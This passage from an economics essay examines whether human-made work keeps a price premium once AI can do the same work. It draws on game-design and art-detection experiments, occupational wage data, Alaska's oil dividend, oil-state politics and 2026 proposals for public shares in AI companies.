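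In the first study, buyers offered an average of $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for the amateurs'. Professionals did better than the amateurs but worse than the AI. Buyers in a later study also rated the AI's games as more creative. Both groups of designers had expected to beat the AI, the amateurs by 9 cents and the professionals by 17.

To test whether buyers would pay more for a game because a person designed it, Conlon and Schwardmann told only some of them whether each game's designer was a human or an AI. Across both studies, buyers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human-designed ones when they didn't know the designer, and 6.0 cents more when they did. That 0.8-cent difference could easily be due to chance. In the later study, knowing that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference to buyers' offers.

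These results may not apply to work made with less help from AI. Every designer used AI to write the code, and the label told buyers so. An earlier experiment, *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, found that people marked down art labelled as AI work even when the AI had only assisted an artist. So buyers may not have thought of any of these games as human-made. They also paid less than a dollar for a game by a stranger. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* observes that many writers and artists now live on voluntary payments from people who could read or watch for free. Those supporters know whose work they are paying for and may care more about that person than about human work in general.

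The premium may also be larger for things that other people can't have. In one of Imas's experiments, people offered roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others, chosen at random, would not be allowed to buy it. In another, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy instead of one of many added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to that of an AI-made one. Imas thinks buyers see AI work as something anybody could reproduce, whatever the seller promises.

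If that is right, human work could remain a status good. But the rich can also compete for status by owning sports teams and rocket companies, or by being richer than each other. Trammell expects wealth to concentrate among people who prefer to compete in these ways, because they are the ones who keep investing.

### When buyers cannot tell

Human artists gain little from a human premium if buyers can't recognise their work. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, buyers who had not been told who designed the games estimated a 59.3% chance that a human had designed the AI's games and a 58.2% chance for the human-designed ones.

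People do slightly better with pictures. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was by a person or an AI. The typical score was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The AI pictures came from 2024 image generators, and pictures from newer generators are probably harder to spot.

The test also asked people to name their favourite picture. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, and the difference was about the same for AI-made and human-made pictures. Of those who most disliked AI art, 47% still chose an AI-made favourite, though this was a smaller share than among those who most liked it. Whatever people thought of AI art, between a third and two fifths of them chose an AI-made favourite and believed a person had made it.

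This could mean that people enjoy a picture more when they think a person made it, or that they assume a person made it because they enjoy it. An experiment with poems somewhat supports the second explanation. Its 230 participants rated each poem before judging who wrote it, and each extra point on a seven-point scale made them 11.5 percentage points more likely to name a human. They also rated the AI's poems higher than the human ones. On either explanation, someone selling a good AI picture without a label can collect the premium that buyers mean to pay to a human artist.

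Suppose buyers would pay $100 for a picture they knew to be human-made and $60 for an AI-made one, and half of all unlabelled pictures come from AI. An unlabelled picture then sells for about $80. A painter who needs $90 to cover time and materials gives up, which raises the share of AI pictures in the market and lowers the price further. Buyers would still pay more for a picture they knew to be human-made, but hardly any painters can earn that premium.

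A trustworthy label would solve this problem. Columbia Business School suggests that human artists may be able to protect their prices by clearly distinguishing their work from AI art. But sellers of AI pictures have a reason to use the same label, so somebody would have to check how each picture was made.

Live work needs no certificate that a person did it, because the audience can see the pianist. This should remain true until robots can pass for people. The law could also reserve jobs such as judge for people, regardless of what customers prefer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What will remain for people to do* describes "moral limits" to automation, where a task may need a person's moral judgement. Performance, personal care and jobs like a judge's are therefore more likely to keep a human premium than illustration or writing.

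### What the surviving jobs would pay

Customers who insist on a person may not care which person they get. If a job requires only that the worker be human, billions of people can apply for it. Autor and Thompson show in *Beyond Job Displacement* how much a job's pay depends on whether automation removes its expert tasks or its simple ones.

They compare two office jobs that computers changed over the past four decades. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, which left accounting clerks with the difficult parts of the work. Fewer people could do the job, and those who could earned more. Inventory clerks used to need training to track stock and work out prices, but handheld scanners took over those tasks and left them mostly counting and stocking shelves. Many more people could then do the job, and its pay fell. The last column of the table is the product of the other two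 changes.

| | Wage | Number of jobs | Total pay in the occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | +39% | −32% | −5% |
| Inventory clerks | −13% | +175% | +139% |

Accounting clerks' hourly wages rose, but the occupation's total pay fell slightly. Inventory clerks' hourly wages fell, while their occupation's total pay more than doubled. Computers therefore appear to have helped accounting clerks and hurt inventory clerks if we look only at hourly pay, but the opposite if we look only at total pay.

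Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wage rose by 18%, and employment tended to fall. They measured expertise by how specialised the vocabulary in job descriptions was. The measure is clever but imperfect, because a job's description can gain jargon without the job becoming harder.

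In health care, they expect AI that diagnoses illness to lower doctors' pay, because diagnosis is among doctors' most expert tasks. Nurse practitioners could then take on more of the work and might earn more. If AI later took over the nurses' expert tasks too, their remaining work might be mainly to offer kindness and company. By the same reasoning, many people could then find work in care, but at low wages. Imas reassures readers that they won't need to be Picasso to work in the relational sector. That would make jobs easier to get, but it would also tend to lower pay, as low barriers to entry did for inventory clerks.

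Wages could still be high if demand for human company grew enough. In Trammell's first example, everybody ends up providing human services, and pay is high because there are no more people to hire. In Autor and Thompson's most pessimistic case, beachfront property is still scarce, but human work has no scarcity value left and most people have nothing to sell.

A few stars might also take most of the remaining labour income, because a singer can reach the whole world with one recording, while a nurse can look after only a few patients at once. Trammell notes that the labour share could stay well above zero just because of a few top entertainers, while everybody else's wages shrank as a share of GDP.

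Suppose output per person rises from $100 to $1,000 while the labour share falls from 60% to 20%. Average pay rises from $60 to $200. If stars receive three quarters of all pay, the average for everybody else is $50, less than before.

For over a century, recorded music has tested whether people will still pay for live performers. Anyone can now hear the best performers in history for almost nothing, yet EIG notes that bars in nearly every American town still pay bands to play, even terrible ones. Live performance therefore spreads some of the money beyond the stars, but not much, because the country spends so little on the arts.

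Human stars might not earn that money by being better than machines. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for a group of exceptional designers whose games beat the AI's best and found no sign of one. They caution that music and books, where fame matters more, may be different.

Their experiment also suggests that people can lose some of their pride in a job before they lose the job. Designers who had watched the AI make a game then made more creative games. But their pride in those games fell by 0.14 standard deviations, and they became less willing to pay to have them shown on a public website.

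## Alaska and the oil states, where income comes without work

If machines did nearly all the work and only a few people could still earn a good wage, most people would have to live on income from assets. Alaskans already do this on a small scale, and citizens of some oil states do it on a larger one. Their experience provides some evidence about whether people who live this way keep any political power, but less about what other people would respect them for.

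### A yearly payment for living in Alaska

In the 1970s, Alaska's legislators quickly spent an oil windfall of nearly $900 million. Voters then set up the Alaska Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and invests them in shares, bonds, property and other assets. By 2025 it was worth more than $80 billion. The fund now depends much more on its investments than on oil. Oil revenue fell from 12.2% of the fund's value in 1982 to 0.6% in 2016, according to *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022).

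Since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from its Permanent Fund. The original formula divides about a tenth of the fund's total returns over five years equally among applicants who have lived in the state for at least a year. If the fund earns $20 billion in five years and 625,000 people apply, each gets $3,200. Most dividends have been smaller, partly because the state stopped following the formula in 2016. They were $331 in 1984, $2,072 in 2015 and $1,000 in 2025.

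Jones and Marinescu tested whether the dividend led Alaskans to work less. Almost everybody in the state gets it, so they compared Alaska with a "synthetic Alaska", an average of other states weighted to resemble Alaska in employment, age, education and industry before the payments began. For employment, the average combined Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. If the dividend made people give up work, employment in the real Alaska should have fallen below employment in the synthetic one.

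Between 1982 and 2014, employment was on average 0.1 percentage points higher in the real Alaska than in synthetic Alaska. Jones and Marinescu then repeated the comparison 1,836 times, mostly assuming the dividend had begun in some other state or year, and about 94% of these comparisons produced a larger difference. But the proportion of Alaskans working part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher than in synthetic Alaska, an increase of 17%, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that big. The increase seems to have come largely from married women. Some people probably cut their hours, while others may have taken a part-time job instead of none.

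The employment estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 3.3. Research on lottery winners implies that a payment of this size should lower employment by about 1.7 points, which is well within that range. Jones and Marinescu think the dividend made some people less keen to work, but that Alaskans spent it in local shops and restaurants, which then hired more staff. Their data offer some support for this, because the dividend seemed to reduce work in industries that sell mostly outside the state and so gain little from local spending.

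If machines ran the shops and restaurants, spending the dividend would create work for machines instead of people, and nothing would offset people's reduced interest in working. Alaska's dividend is also far too small to live on. A $1,000 dividend equals 50 hours' pay at $20 an hour.

### Oil money as a salary, or hardly at all

Kuwait shares much of its oil income by giving citizens government jobs. About four fifths of working Kuwaitis have one, while foreigners do most of the work in private companies. The government usually pays Kuwaitis more than a private employer would for similar work, so part of their salary is in effect a share of the oil money.

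Statisticians still count the whole salary as income from work. If a government paid out AI profits as salaries, the labour share could stay high long after human work had stopped being scarce.

Equatorial Guinea's government has shared much less of its oil income. Oil made the country one of the richest in Africa per person, yet a 2006 survey found that about three quarters of the population lived below the national poverty line. Teodoro Obiang has been president since 1979. Foreign companies produce the oil, and the government needs little from most of its citizens.

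### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could put every government in the position of an oil state. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do less for ordinary people than countries with more varied economies.

The argument starts from the reasons powerful people have for looking after everybody else. Governments tax workers and companies employ them, so both gain when people are healthy and well educated. If AI did the work, taxes and profits would come from AI instead, and this selfish reason would disappear.

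Suppose $10,000 of schooling raises a child's lifetime earnings by $50,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $15,000, so it would pay for the schooling even if it didn't care about the child. If competition from AI cut the gain in earnings to $10,000, the government would get back only $3,000. It would then pay for the schooling only if it wanted educated citizens for their own sake or feared losing an election.

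Drago and Laine don't think this outcome is inevitable. They want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and to spread it widely. They also want to strengthen democratic institutions while people still have economic power. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a similar danger, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho treats it as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

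Research on oil gives this argument mixed support. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. He found signs that governments with oil money used low taxes and generous spending to reduce the pressure for democracy. They also spent more on their security forces.

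But those countries might have been undemocratic even without oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, some from as early as 1800, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They found no sign that countries became less democratic as their income from oil and minerals grew, and in some tests the reverse. *Oil Price Shocks, Income, and Democracy* (2012) found that oil exporters tended to become more democratic after the price of oil rose.

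Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that such a long period hides a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Once governments took over the industry, oil did seem to help dictators stay in power. If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect of AI on democracy would depend heavily on who collected the profits. Leaving them with a few private owners would not necessarily be safer than giving them to the state, since those owners could become powerful enough to control it.

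Norway has avoided the curse so far. It found large amounts of oil in 1969, and its oil fund is now worth around $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 per inhabitant. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund a year, which is the return it expects after inflation. This covers nearly a quarter of its budget. It spends the money on public services and pays no personal dividend.

Norway's success is good evidence that voters can keep control of a huge unearned income. But Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil, and it still depends on its people's work and taxes. The intelligence curse concerns a government that doesn't need workers, and no democracy has yet been in that position.

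### Power without being needed at work

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even then. Some economists argue that democracy spread because industry gave many workers economic power and made it easy for them to organise. On that view, people could stay powerful only if developers kept human work scarce for ever. Trammell and Patel consider trying to do that hopeless.

Political power has been compared to physical fitness. People once got fit by working, and obesity rose when work became less physical, but the solution was to exercise at the gym rather than return to farm work. Similarly, if jobs no longer gave people political power, they might have to maintain it deliberately.

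The example of retired people suggests that voters can protect their income even when few employers need them. Retirees vote in large numbers, and politicians in rich countries are often afraid to cut pensions. But workers pay for most of those pensions and expect to need one themselves, which gives retirees allies that a population with no workers would not have.

Alaskans have had less success in protecting their dividend. It is popular, and in a 2017 survey cited by Jones and Marinescu, 40% said it had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference to their lives. But in 2016 low oil prices caused a state budget deficit, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the veto, so the state has to decide every year how much to spend on the dividend and how much on services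 such as schools and police.

In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who promised to restore the full dividend, but payments have mostly stayed well below what the old formula would give. Paying the full amount would probably require deep cuts to services or a state income tax, which Alaska abolished in 1980. It would be harder to take income away from people who owned shares in their own names, though they could sell the shares and end up with nothing.

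### Income without a role

Even a secure income might not replace everything people get from a job. In a chapter on what people have to fear once AI can do all work, the economist Betsey Stevenson (2025) separates the problem of sharing the income from that of finding meaning. Research on unemployment, retirement and lottery wins helps distinguish the two.

Unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs. In *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998), Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed the same Germans over several years and found that losing a job lowered life satisfaction much more than the lost income did.

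In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues tested whether a job benefits people beyond the income it provides. Among 745 people in refugee camps in Bangladesh, they offered some a simple job and gave others the same amount of money without work. The job improved psychological well-being much more than the money did, and 66% of the workers were willing to keep working for a while without pay. Refugees in the camps had few other ways to fill the day, so a job may have meant more to them than it would to most people.

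On average, retirement hurts people less than unemployment does, which suggests that people don't simply need to work. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) found that unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired. Their days had hardly changed, but nobody expected them to have a job any more.

Unemployment might hurt less if hardly anybody worked. Andrew Clark's *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003) found that unemployed people in Britain, especially men, suffered less when more of the people around them were also out of work.

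But losing work can still be miserable when a whole community loses it together. When the textile mill in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, most families lost their livelihood. Researchers found that people borrowed about half as many library books as before, although they had far more time to read. The villagers were also very poor, so it is hard to know how much of their apathy came from having nothing to do.

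Lottery winners are in the opposite position, because they gain money without losing their role. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after the draw in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020). Large prizes made people more satisfied with their lives, and the effect showed no sign of wearing off. The effect on day-to-day happiness was smaller. Winners didn't stop working in large numbers. An earlier Swedish study found that a prize worth $100,000 lowered yearly earnings by only about $1,100.

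Being without a job therefore hurts people when others think they should have one, but getting money without working doesn't seem to make them unhappy. Kuwait's public jobs may protect people from this harm better than Alaska's dividend would if it had to replace wages, at least while the workers believe their work is useful.

### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

The economist John Maynard Keynes expected people to change their ideas about what deserves respect. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that within a century living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high. People would work perhaps fifteen hours a week, mainly to satisfy an old habit. He thought many would find the change hard, and pointed to wealthy wives who no longer had housework to do and couldn't find anything to replace it.

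Keynes hoped that people would stop admiring the love of money and would honour those who could teach them to "pluck the hour and the day virtuously and well".

Keynes was about right on income but wrong on hours, since full-time employees in rich countries still usually work 35 to 40 hours a week. He knew that the wish to be better off than other people might never be satisfied, but he gave it little weight. He also imagined everybody working a little less each decade. AI might instead end some people's jobs while their neighbours kept theirs, and research on unemployment suggests that this would hurt far more than a gradual fall in everyone's hours.

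People can earn esteem without a wage, though, as parents, volunteers and amateur athletes already do. Many of these activities would still be worthwhile after full automation, because a faster machine doesn't spoil a race between friends. But someone whose pride came from supporting a family or curing patients might find them a poor substitute.

### Giving the public shares in AI companies

Some politicians and AI companies want to do with AI profits what Alaska did with oil. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take half the shares of the largest AI companies in a one-time tax and put them in a public fund. The bill would apply to companies with more than $200 million in yearly sales (Fortune, 2026). Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that the fund could start by paying everyone in the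 country more than $1,000 a year. A seven-member commission would also use the fund's votes to block company decisions it thought harmful.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), first published in April, proposed a milder version, a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns to citizens. The Decoder points out that OpenAI left open who would pay for the fund. By July OpenAI was in early talks about giving the US government a 5% stake in the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026).

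*MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that President Trump likes the idea of making the public partners in AI companies. But Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) describes stakes that companies would give voluntarily, such as 2% of a $3 trillion company. The table shows what stakes of different sizes would be worth to each of about 342 million Americans if the government distributed all the money.

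| Public stake | Total value | Value per person | Yearly payment per person at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of a $3 trillion company | $60 billion | $175 | $9 |
| 5% of a $3 trillion company | $150 billion | $440 | $22 |
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $1,020 |

Even the largest of these payments is only about as much as Alaska's 2025 dividend. It would also be hard to fund at first. Paying 5% of $7 trillion would take $350 billion a year. Because the fund would own only half the shares, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends to cover that. If they paid less, the fund would have to sell shares every year to make up the difference. If share prices halved, a 5% payment would fall to about $510. Sanders's office says the companies would bear any losses, but people who had come to rely on the payment would lose too.

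The blogger Cameron (2026) objects in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are also very different from the industries behind Norway's and Alaska's funds. An oil field stays where it is, and its oil remains valuable whoever owns it. But an AI company has to keep raising money to build better models, and investors who had just lost half their shares might be slow to provide more.

A public stake could also make the government a worse regulator because, as Axios notes, it would give the government a financial reason to help AI companies grow. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies want this as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. And if Drago and Laine are right, a government that lived on AI dividends would need its citizens less. Paying the money directly to people would reduce that danger, but Alaska's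 experience suggests that legislators would be tempted to keep some of it when the budget was tight.

Even so, the idea is popular. In a survey described by Stanciuc (2026) in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, 69% of respondents supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund.

None of these American plans had become law by late August 2026. If Sanders's bill passed, companies might challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The White House had published no details of its own plan by July. Trump ordered officials in February 2025 to plan a national wealth fund, and American Action Forum counts more than a dozen companies in which his administration has since taken shares, but neither the order nor the shareholdings pays people a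 dividend.

Britain went a little further in 2026 and launched a £500 million public fund for AI, about £7 per person. The government will invest it in British start-ups to make the country less dependent on foreign AI.
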